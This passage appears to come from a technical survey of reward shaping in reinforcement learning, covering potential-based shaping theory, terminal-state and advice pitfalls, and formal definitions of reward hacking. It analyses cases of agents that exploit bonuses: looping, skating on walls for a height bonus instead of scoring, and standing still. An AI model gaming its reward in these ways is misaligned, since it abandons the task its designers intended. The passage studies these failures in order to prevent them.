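Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote this account and reduce it to a small example. Every move carries a penalty of 1, each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back therefore earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth for ever earns a discounted total of only about 51, so the agent should ride to the goal. Above about 0.995, it should keep going back and forth. As with the stay bonus, a higher discount factor favours collecting the bonus over reaching the goal.

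Later retellings are not always accurate. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the bicycle as collecting reward by riding in small circles near the goal, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm described wide circles around the start. The same paper repeats a story about a soccer robot, which it credits to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). The robot was rewarded each time it touched the ball and not penalised for breaking contact, so it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, mentions this behaviour only as something that an agent might learn. Neither retelling gives measurements, so the story is best treated as an illustration. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of shaping to reward terms that lack a particular mathematical form, which prevents an agent from making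 a net gain in shaping reward by going in a loop.

A commercial video game provides better evidence. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained to play a three-a-side ball game on an oval skating arena. A team earned a reward of 2 for each point it scored and smaller rewards, starting at 0.05, for carrying the ball past checkpoints. To encourage skating on the walls, the designers also gave the player with the ball a bonus that grew with height on the wall, up to 0.003. The agents soon unlearned how to score and collected this bonus instead. The paper includes the training curve, so readers have measurements as well as a description of what happened.

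A point was worth at least 667 of these bonuses, whereas the goal in the road-crossing game is worth only 100 stay bonuses. But a goal ended the training episode, so an agent that scored stopped receiving bonuses. Whether wall skating was the best policy depends on the discount factor and on how often the bonus came, and Iskander and colleagues report neither. If the bonus came once per decision, skating on the wall forever would be worth as much as an immediate point only if the discount factor were about 0.9985 or higher. With a lower discount factor, the agents could have earned more by scoring. In that case, they would have gone wrong because the bonus was immediate, while a point required a long sequence of moves.

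The designers also tried rewarding passes, and the agents exploited that reward in the same way. Once the designers removed both bonuses and rewarded only progress towards winning, the agents learned to coordinate their passes and to use the walls to avoid opponents. Skating on the walls didn't need its own reward because it helped the agents win. The stay bonus in the road-crossing game is hardly needed either, since the crash penalty already gives the agent a reason to wait for traffic.

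In Roller Champions, training with penalties also eventually led to agents that performed no actions. Each team received a penalty whenever its opponents earned a reward, and agents could at first choose actions that were impossible at that moment. Blocking the impossible actions was essential to successful training, according to Iskander and colleagues. They warn that agents can become "superstitious", meaning that they link a reward or penalty to an action that did not cause it. If that explains the inactivity, a penalty can discourage movement even when it isn't given for moving, though this is a remark and not a controlled result.

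Two competitors in the walking contests had similar trouble with bonuses. Akimov tried a bonus for bending the knees, but the agents kept their knees bent all the time when its weight was high and ignored the bonus when its weight was low. Akimov found no useful setting and removed it. Ljungström tried positive rewards for good posture and movement, but the agent pursued them for their own sake, so the final version used only penalties.

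### Adding penalties after the agent has learned the task

If standing still is only a local optimum, an agent may avoid it by learning the task before penalties are added. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated movement tasks. The task reward was between 0 and 1 per step, and the full reward also included a penalty for large actions, which an agent could avoid entirely by doing nothing. One group of agents trained on the full reward from the start. The other trained on the task reward alone until the policy reliably chose actions with high value by the agent's own estimates, and then trained on the full reward.

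Agents that trained with the penalty from the start often learned only to avoid it. In a task where a simulated finger had to keep an object spinning, for example, they got stuck minimising their effort. Agents that trained with the penalty only later kept or improved their task reward in almost every case, and their advantage grew with the weight of the penalty. Delaying the penalty made less difference on tasks that were easy even with it, and on tasks that agents failed to learn anyway.

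Freitag and colleagues also found that the method's benefit depended on keeping the trained networks. Discarding the experience that the agent had stored in the first phase hardly changed the results. The benefit therefore seems to come from the agent already being able to do the task when the penalty begins. Rane's result with mid-stride starts is consistent with this, since those agents also experienced walking before they had learned to start walking from a standstill.

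In a second set of experiments, a simulated mobile robot had to reach a goal while keeping to a reference speed, staying close to a planned path and moving smoothly. Reaching the goal earned 100. The designers did not penalise collisions, because in their tests a penalty mainly hindered exploration. The smoothness term gave up to 1 per step, with the maximum for not accelerating, so a stationary robot received the full 1 every step. The speed term subtracted about 0.97 when the robot was stationary. If the two terms had equal weight, they nearly cancelled out for a stationary robot.

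Freitag and colleagues scaled these step rewards to run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, and explained that this discouraged the robot from crashing immediately. This explanation is hard to follow, because with rewards between 0 and 1 a crash could only make the robot miss out on further reward, whereas with negative rewards a crash can spare it further penalties. They may have been comparing their choice with a range from −1 to 0, which would favour an early crash.

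Other designers have phased out shaping terms. A reward at the end of the episode gives little guidance at first, so Rudin and colleagues initially rewarded their four-legged robot for any movement toward the target. They removed this reward once the robot was earning half of the maximum task reward, so that it could help the robot discover walking without affecting the final policy. The winners of the prosthetics contest instead used a sequence of tasks, first training the figure to run as fast as it could, which removed any reward for standing still, and then lowering the required speed to 1.25 m/s over five stages. In three runs, this worked better than starting from scratch. However, they were aiming for a stable and natural gait, and they do not mention agents that stood still.

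Changing the order of training can't help when the final rewards make stillness the best policy. On the empty road, an agent trained with only the task reward might learn to cross. But if the designer then added the stay bonus of 0.1, further training would push the agent to stop crossing, much as the Roller Champions agents unlearned how to score.

Another approach changes how penalties combine with the task reward. For a robot that dribbles a football, *DribbleBot* (2023) multiplies the two instead of adding them:

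reward = (task reward) × exp(penalties),

where the penalties are negative numbers. A penalty of −1 reduces the reward for that step to 37% of its full value. A robot that avoids every penalty but earns no task reward gets nothing, so it can't profit from standing still away from the ball. The total is never negative either, which removes the incentive to end an episode early. But the formula relies on a task reward at every step. In the road-crossing game, the agent earns no task reward until it reaches the goal or crashes, so penalties for moving sideways or back would be multiplied by zero and disappear.

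## When does shaping leave the best policy unchanged, and can patience take that form?

DribbleBot's formula only works when the task pays out at every step. Ng, Harada and Russell found a more general safeguard in 1999: a form of shaping term that designers can add to any task reward without changing the best policy. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually an estimate of how good the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping term

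F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Broadly, the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back. According to the theorem, the optimal policies under R + F are exactly the optimal policies under R. This holds for any choice of potentials, including foolish ones.

Potential is much like altitude, in that a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes the comparison precise by treating the shaping term as the gradient of the potential, as in vector calculus. The idea is older than its usual citation. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

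### Why the theorem holds

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to the potential of every state between the first and the last, which leaves only

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The first of these terms shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The cancellation holds for every possible sequence of states, so it also holds on average when chance affects what happens.

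Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. If a policy's return is 0.5 below the best policy's without shaping, it is still 0.5 below with shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any shaping term that lacks this form changes the best policy in some environment. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. A shaping term that doesn't come from a potential must give different total shaping rewards to some pair of routes between the same two states, whereas a potential gives all such routes the same total. If the two totals differ by 0.1, those routes are the only ones available, and the route with less shaping reward is better for the task by 0.05, then the shaping term makes the worse route earn more overall.

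The converse still allows other shaping terms to be harmless in some environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policies in a given environment. A change is harmless if each state can be assigned a value such that an action's new reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals that value for actions that were optimal before, and is lower for all other actions.

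On the empty road, a stay bonus of 0.05 passes this test. From row 7, moving up is worth 9.41, while staying one step first is worth 0.05 + 0.99 × 9.41 = 9.37. But in traffic, the same bonus roughly halves the reduction in crash risk that justifies a one-step wait. If waiting would lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points, going is better under the task reward alone, but waiting is better with the bonus. Unlike a potential, a small bonus therefore has to be checked against every traffic situation the agent may meet.

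### Terminal states

The proof relies on the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) being zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what happens when it isn't. An agent can end its episode in a bad state, which earns nothing, or a good state, which earns 100. The designer gives the bad state a potential of 1,000, the good state 10 and the starting state 0. With shaping, the bad state earns 1,000γ and the good state earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the bad state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as nearly every discount factor used in practice is.

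Grześ fixes this by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. The last shaping term then subtracts the potential the agent had built up. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping term itself to zero, but that fails because the potential of the state before the end is never subtracted and so remains in the sum.

The mistake would be easy to make in the road-crossing game. Suppose a designer sets the potential to the number of rows crossed, from 0 in row 7 to 7 at the goal, an agent that crashes keeps the potential of the row where it was hit, and every failed crossing ends in row 1. Under the task reward alone, setting out is better than never leaving if the crossing succeeds at least about half the time. With the leftover potential, a success earns 15.9 instead of 9.4 and a crash loses 3.9 instead of 9.5, so the agent will set out even if four in five attempts end in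 a crash. Setting the potential to zero at both the goal and the crash restores the original threshold.

Step limits need the same treatment. If a 200-step limit cuts an episode off, the agent's current state counts as terminal for that episode, and the last shaping term has to use a potential of zero for it. The state can keep its ordinary potential in other episodes. In games with several agents, such as Mankarious's pairs of frogs, Grześ warns that the leftover term can also create a new equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

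### Looking for a potential behind the stay bonus

On an empty road, an agent that stays put remains in the same state, so the shaping term for staying is γΦ(s) − Φ(s). Without discounting (γ = 1), this term is zero for any potential Φ, so a nonzero bonus for staying cannot have the required form.

With γ = 0.99, the shaping term for staying is −0.01Φ(s). For this to equal the bonus of 0.1 that the game gives in every square, the potential has to be −10 in every square. The terminal states still need a potential of zero. These potentials also determine the shaping term for every other move.

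| Move | Shaping term in the game as designed | Shaping term with a potential of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Up, without reaching the goal | 0 | +0.1 |
| Left or right | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Down | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Move that reaches the goal | 0 | +10 |
| Move that ends in a crash | depends on the direction | +10 |

The potential gives a stay bonus of 0.1, but it gives the same 0.1 for every other move that doesn't end the episode, so waiting is no longer singled out. The +10 on the last move is worth as much as receiving 0.1 on that step and on every later step for ever, so ending the episode neither gains nor loses any shaping reward. Crossing at once is worth 19.41 and never crossing is worth 10. The difference is 9.41, the same as with no shaping, whereas in the game as designed never crossing was worth 0.59 more than crossing at once.

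The bonus for staying put has the same problem when the state includes the positions of moving cars. Staying put then takes the agent from one state to another, so a single stay can earn a positive shaping term even without discounting. But if the cars return to their starting positions after eight steps, as they might in *Quantum Frog*, eight stays in a row form a loop, and giving 0.1 for each stay again requires a potential of −10.

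The movement penalties fail as well. Moving left and then right returns the agent to where it started with a loss of 0.2, and so does moving down and then up. Without discounting, rewards from a potential would add up to zero over each loop. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 for every sideways move requires a potential of +10 in every square, but the stay bonus requires −10, so no potential can produce both.

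A designer might add a count of past stays to the state and set the potential to 0.1 times that count. The first stay then earns 0.099, which looks like the bonus. Each further stay earns 0.001 less than the one before, so the hundredth earns nothing and later ones lose reward. When the agent reaches the goal, the last move subtracts 0.1 for every time it stayed. The discounted shaping terms still add up to zero over the whole episode.

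### What a potential can do for patience

Shaping that cannot change the best policy cannot add a preference that the task reward lacks. It can help a delivery robot learn that waiting at kerbs avoids collisions, but a designer who wants calmness for its own sake has to include it in the task reward and decide how much delay to accept for it.

Helping the agent discover patience can still be useful. Suppose the agent is at the kerb, where the potential is 9, and the square ahead is in the path of a lorry, where the potential is −10. Stepping out earns 0.99 × (−10) − 9 = −18.9. The crash on the next step earns −10 from the task reward and +10 from the shaping term, which cancel out. Shaping therefore brings the penalty one step earlier, to the move that caused the crash. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same benefit in balancing a pole on a cart, where a potential that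 falls as the pole tilts gives the agent evidence that tilting is bad well before the pole falls.

The potential that gives the clearest guidance is the value of each state under the best policy. Klassen's slides show that the best obtainable return from every state is then zero. Every best action earns zero on average, and every other action earns a negative amount equal to what the agent loses by taking it. On the empty road, staying in row 7 would earn −0.094, the loss from one step's delay. This potential would therefore penalise waiting at an empty road, which the stay bonus rewards, and would also penalise stepping out in front of a lorry. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice potentials are rough estimates.

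Potential-based shaping also preserves ties, which a designer may sometimes want to break. While an agent in row 7 waits for a lorry to pass, standing still for two steps and shuffling left and right may be equally good for the task. Both end in the same state, so no potential can favour either one. A penalty of 0.001 on sideways moves makes standing still better, without any stay bonus. It raises the reduction in crash risk needed to justify a sidestep by only about 1%, from 0.485 to 0.490 percentage points. The penalty is not derived from a potential, so it would do harm in some environment, but here the designer can calculate its effect and may well find it acceptable.

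### Attaching advice to actions

A potential is a function of the state, but "wait" is advice about an action. Several researchers have tried to fit such advice into the theorem for agents that learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state and continuing from there.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial Q-values are higher by each state's potential, Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both agents change their Q-values by the same amounts throughout training, so their Q-values always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the two agents choose actions in the same way under most common action-selection rules.

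A potential thus has the same effect as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. This is why it cannot give the agent a lasting preference. Even if the designer guesses that the kerb is a very good place to be, the agent will eventually learn what the kerb is worth under the task reward.

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the idea to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. The shaping term becomes

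F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a is the current action and a′ is the next one. A designer could now set Φ to 1 for staying and 0 for every other action. However, the cancellation leaves over −Φ(s, a), which is no longer the same for all actions. The learned value of staying comes out too low by 1. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it compares actions.

Skipping this step would reverse the advice's effect. If waiting lowers the risk of a crash by 3 percentage points, it is worth about 0.49 more than going. But its shaped value is 0.51 lower, so an agent that relied on shaped values alone would step into the road. An agent that adds the advice back will wait. The advice affects what the agent tries first, but the agent would also have waited without it once it had learned the true values.

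*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes another difficulty. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent repeats it, then without discounting the shaping term is 1 − 1 = 0, and the encouragement disappears. The simplest case is an agent that repeatedly chooses to stay in the same state.

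Their solution was to let the designer write any reward as advice, such as a plain stay bonus, and have the agent learn a potential from it. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second set of estimates, Φ, using the negative of the advice as the reward. The current estimates serve as the potential, which therefore changes during training. Once the estimates settle, the shaping term equals the designer's advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy for the task would also stay the same if all the estimates started at zero.

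The road-crossing game shows that something is wrong with this claim. An agent that always stays would learn an estimate of −10 for staying, the same number as before, and would then receive 0.1 per step. An agent that always moves up would learn an estimate of 0 and receive nothing extra. This is the designer's original stay bonus, which makes never crossing the best policy on an empty road, so no method can reproduce it in full and also leave the best policy unchanged.

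Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, and Harutyunyan co-wrote the correction. From any moment in training, the later shaping terms add up to minus the estimate at that moment, but the original proof used the estimate at the start of training. Starting the estimate at zero therefore removes the bias only for the agent's first move. To remove it from every move, the agent has to add back the current estimate each time it chooses. In the road-crossing game, the shaped value of staying for ever is 10 and the estimate is −10. Adding them gives 0, the true value of never crossing, so the bonus has no effect on the final choice.

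Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of four squares, using advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method did not settle on the best policy, even with more exploration, while agents using the corrected method did. But the corrected method did not speed up learning, which is the other purpose of shaping. Agents learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Positive advice makes the estimates increasingly negative, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one it was trained with. This discourages the action that the advice recommends.

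They proposed a replacement that leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and keeps the advice in a separate estimate. When it chooses an action, it adds the advice with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. This method found the best policy despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because they tuned the rate at which the weight fell separately for each kind of advice. In the four-square grid, the best setting removed bad advice ten times as fast as good advice, and a designer doesn't usually know in advance which kind they are giving. Whatever the rate, advice to wait has no influence left by the end of training.

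A potential can change during training and still cancel, as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it arrived. In a framework from August 2026, Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training, and distinguishes a reward that varies with the state from one whose formula the designer or the algorithm revises. A bonus for waiting only when a car is near varies with the state. It is more sensible than a bonus for waiting anywhere, but the original theorem covers it only if it is derived from a potential. Bahrpeyma treats the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stably the agent learns as unresolved.

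The same limit applies to bonuses for curiosity, which designers use to make agents explore. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into potential-based form so that the optimal policies stay the same. This works well for exploration, because the designer wants curiosity only as a means of learning the task. It would not help a designer who wants calm behaviour after training, because the converted bonus could not make calmer policies optimal if they weren't already.

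### When one reward can be hacked through another

The theorem compares best policies, but trained agents often fall short of the best. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore compared the full rankings that two rewards give to a set of policies. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two rewards, the rewards are hackable when the set contains policies π and π′ with

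J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if a change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

Two rewards can share a best policy and still be hackable. On the empty road with a stay bonus of 0.05 and no other shaping, the best policy is to cross at once, as it is under the task reward. An agent that shuffles from side to side for 200 steps before crossing gets a return of 1.26 under either reward, while one that stands still forever gets 0 under the task reward and 5 with the bonus. Switching from shuffling to standing still would therefore improve an agent's shaped return but make it worse at the task.

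Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable pairs of rewards are very rare. If the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so we can picture each policy as a point in space and each reward as the direction in which return increases. Unless the two directions agree, some small change in policy raises one return and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies with close to the best return doesn't help, because the set still contains policies that differ in this way.

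Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it shifts all returns from the same start state by the same amount. The stay bonus fails it at both 0.05 and 0.1.

The result changes if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is really worth 1, a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. They proved that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, every reward has at least one other reward that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Likewise, if the designer compares only crossing at once with never crossing, a stay bonus of 0.05 is unhackable with respect to the task reward.

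The definition also applies to the task reward itself. Suppose a designer would accept slower crossings in return for a calmer agent. The reward that expresses everything the designer wants then differs from R, and the pair is almost certainly hackable. Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of policies under R unchanged. Skalse and colleagues argue similarly that a reward for a narrow task will conflict somewhere with a reward for broad human values, though they caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition. They also note that hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking, because some of the policies that make a pair hackable are ones an agent is unlikely to learn.

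*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes a looser one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates and uses in a proof. The looser definition considers only rewards that are correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, which excludes rewards that were never sensible stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Such a correlated reward is hackable if the best policy under it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

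The reference policy here is a hand-written rule that crosses an empty road at once, and the task reward is treated as the true reward. With a stay bonus of 0.1, the best policy under the shaped reward never crosses and earns 0 on the task, against 9.41 for the reference policy, so the shaped reward is hackable. With a bonus of 0.05, the best policy crosses at once and the shaped reward is not hackable. The reference policy never stays, so it earns the same rewards with either bonus as with none. A designer who compared the shaped reward with the task reward only on well-behaved agents would therefore not discover that the larger bonus makes never crossing the best policy.

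## Does the guarantee protect an agent while it is still learning?

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell compares policies by their returns over whole episodes. An agent in training adjusts its policy after single rewards or short runs of them, before the shaping terms of an episode can cancel. As Bahrpeyma notes, the theorem constrains the set of optimal policies but doesn't describe how a learner reaches them. Individual steps can still earn positive shaping rewards on a loop that brings no net gain.

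In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much this matters on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent starts in one corner of a 9×9 map and has to reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, with shorter routes earning more. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 patch of its surroundings.

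All 160 runs used the PPO training algorithm (proximal policy optimisation) with the same settings. Only the reward and the size of the view changed, with ten runs for each combination. Khabibullaev and Dandekar fixed their measures and statistical tests before they began. They compared two negative potentials that start at −1 and rise to 0 at the goal. One is based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other on the length of the shortest path around walls and lava.

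### What a single step earns

The shaping term splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets rewards progress, while the per-step term applies even if the agent doesn't move. At γ = 0.99 this term equals −0.01 times the potential, so a negative potential rewards the agent for standing still, and the reward grows with distance from the goal. An agent that spends all 324 steps at its starting distance collects 3.24 from this term before discounting, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 0.1. A positive potential penalizes standing still.

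A designer can turn the positive reward for waiting into a negative one by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This changes the return of every policy from the same start by the same amount, apart from a small remainder at the time limit, but it changes individual rewards considerably. In the road-crossing game, suppose the potential is minus the row number, from −7 at the kerb to −1 just before the goal. Adding 8 makes it run from 1 to 7. The table gives the rewards with no stay bonus or movement penalties.

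| Event | Potential from −7 to −1 | Potential from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in row 7 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Moving up from row 7 | +1.06 | +0.98 |
| Crash on a move from row 4 | −6 | −14 |
| Reaching the goal from row 1 | +11 | +3 |
| Advantage of crossing an empty road at once over never crossing | 9.41 | 9.41 |

The best policy is the same in both columns, but an agent that has just started learning has little to guide it except its latest rewards. The first potential gives it a small positive reward for waiting and reduces the penalty for crashing. The second increases the penalty for crashing but reduces the reward for reaching the goal.

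### Early deaths in the lava

Terminal states must have a potential of zero, so when potentials are negative elsewhere, the step that ends an episode also earns a reward, even if the episode ends badly. Khabibullaev and Dandekar credit this observation to *Reward Machines* (2020), which gives a method for computing potentials automatically from the structure of a task. With the straight-line potential in LavaCrossing, an agent halfway along the route earns about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal.

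Dying is still never the best policy, because an agent that reaches the goal collects the same discounted shaping total plus the task reward. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training, and it did. In the table, early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps. Average success is the success rate in regular tests, averaged over all of training.

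| Reward in LavaCrossing | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Average success, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view | Average success, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 22.5% | 56% | 18.7% | 44% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 84% | 43.0% | 79% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 45% | 58.2% | 45% |
| Bonus for progress only | 7.7% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Agents without shaping soon learned to avoid the lava but kept having trouble finding the opening. In five runs with the larger view, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, and agents trained with it learned faster with either view. With the smaller view, however, they died more than twice as often early in training as agents without shaping. The straight-line potential increased deaths further and did not detectably improve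 learning.

The reward for ending an episode applies to both potentials, so it cannot by itself explain why the straight-line one caused so many more deaths. A likely reason is that the straight line often leads directly into the lava, while the shortest path leads to the gap. The comparisons of deaths were not among the pre-registered tests, but the differences are large. With the smaller view, death rates under the straight-line potential and under no shaping differed by 39 percentage points (95% interval 30 to 48).

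Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential by about 0.118 in cells next to lava. Early deaths stayed at 56.3% and learning was no faster. This is probably because an agent loses about 0.118 when it enters such a cell but gets about 0.118 more than before if it then steps into the lava, which cancels the loss.

The road-crossing game is less prone to this problem because its task reward penalises a crash, whereas death in the lava earns no task reward. With the negative potential above, a crash from row 4 still earns −6. But if a designer scaled the potential so that it fell below −10 in the middle of the road, and the agent crashed there, that step would earn a positive reward.

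### Agents that went round in circles

The progress-only bonus in the table rewards every increase in the straight-line potential and does not penalize decreases. None of the 20 runs with this bonus, ten on each task, learned to reach the goal. Their agents walked in loops, and an episode that ran out of time earned 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses. Spread evenly over 324 steps, that is worth about 3.3 after discounting, whereas a direct route to the goal earns less than 2 from the bonus and the task reward together. Looping was therefore the better policy under this reward, as it was for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent. These agents also had the fewest early deaths, so a designer who looked only at accidents would have chosen the one reward under which no agent learned to reach the goal.

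A second group of looping agents is harder to explain, because their reward was potential-based. On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. Nearly every training episode in those runs lasted the full 324 steps. Before discounting, the total reward for such an episode was 2.51 to 2.77, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for an episode that reached the goal. The reward for standing still was an obvious possible cause.

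To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, so that standing still was penalized instead of rewarded. In the runs that learned, episodes that ran out of time now lost 0.61 to 0.85 in shaping rewards, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 for episodes that reached the goal. Even so, 2 of 10 runs never learned, so the reward for standing still cannot be the whole explanation. The straight-line runs support this conclusion, because that potential also rewards standing still and all ten of its runs on the same task and view learned.

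The test does not show that the payment was harmless. The shift also weakened the reward for reaching the goal, so the failures with and without it may have had different causes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other explanations but tested neither. One is the scale of the shaping rewards, since the training code continually rescales rewards. The other is that shaping may make prediction harder for the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future return. With shaping, the critic has to predict the ordinary return minus the potential, but the potential depends on the agent's position on the whole map, and a small view may not reveal that position.

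The three failures with shaping could also be due to chance. All ten runs without shaping learned, but if shaping made no difference, three failures among twenty runs would still all fall in the same group about one time in five. The evidence that shaping can slow learning is stronger for the straight-line potential, which lowered average success on this task and view from 94% to 82% in a pre-registered comparison (p = 0.002).

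Khabibullaev and Dandekar also asked whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less, and found no clear sign that it does. They tried the shifted potential only on the task without lava, so we don't know whether a positive potential would have reduced early deaths.

### Why a constant can decide whether an agent learns

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a constant added to the potential affects a beginner. Suppose all of an agent's Q-values start at the same number, Q₀. When the agent first tries an action, its estimate for that action rises if

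shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀,

and falls if the reward is smaller. An agent that usually picks the action with the highest estimate will then repeat the action or avoid it.

At the kerb in the road-crossing game, with Q₀ = 0, the negative potential gives a reward of 0.07 for staying. If the agent tries staying first, its estimate of staying's value rises, and it tends to keep standing there until a random action moves it on. With the positive potential, the reward for staying is −0.01, and the agent tries something else. Neither response has anything to do with traffic, so an agent that stands at the kerb early in training may only be reacting to the constant in its potential.

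Müller and Kudenko tested the idea on an empty 25×25 grid, with a potential based on the exact number of moves to the goal. They started the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1 and tried several constants with each. For each starting value, only the constant that matched it led to the best policy within 250,000 training steps. For a starting value of 1, the matching constant raises each ordinary reward by just 0.05.

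The remedy can cause trouble at the end of an episode. When every step had a reward of −1, the matching constant had to add 1 to the reward for each step before the last. At the discount factor of 0.95 used here, that meant lowering all the potentials by 20, which added 20 to the reward for the last step of every episode, including episodes cut off by the step limit. Some runs learned very quickly, but in others the agent kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, and had not learned by the end of training.

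The same arithmetic may explain a result on Cart Pole, in which an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Constants that lowered the ordinary rewards or left them unchanged helped the agent learn, but constants that raised them left its score close to zero. At γ = 0.99, raising each ordinary reward by 1 also adds 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls.

Wiewiora proved that a potential is equivalent to a first guess at the Q-values for agents that store a separate value for every state and action. With such agents, a designer might avoid these problems by choosing better first guesses. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. For the same reason, Müller and Kudenko did not try to match constants to starting values in their neural-network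 experiments, so the constant becomes one more number to tune.

### Even a perfect potential may not help

In theory, the ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested this potential in a trading game with a known exact solution. They trained five PPO agents with it and five without, in pairs that shared an initial network and market movements. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and shaping helped in three of the five pairs.

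That is weak evidence either way. In the same game, agents without shaping fell about 6 or 7 short of the best payoff, so the interval covers everything from serious harm to closing the whole gap. The experiment suggests one reason good guidance can fail to help. On average, the shaped reward for a single step measured exactly how far the agent's action was from the best one, but shaping also made rewards vary about 75% more from step to step. Wong and Campajola found a clearer effect when they multiplied every reward by 100. This cannot change the best policy either, but it lowered the payoff in all five runs, by 29 on average.

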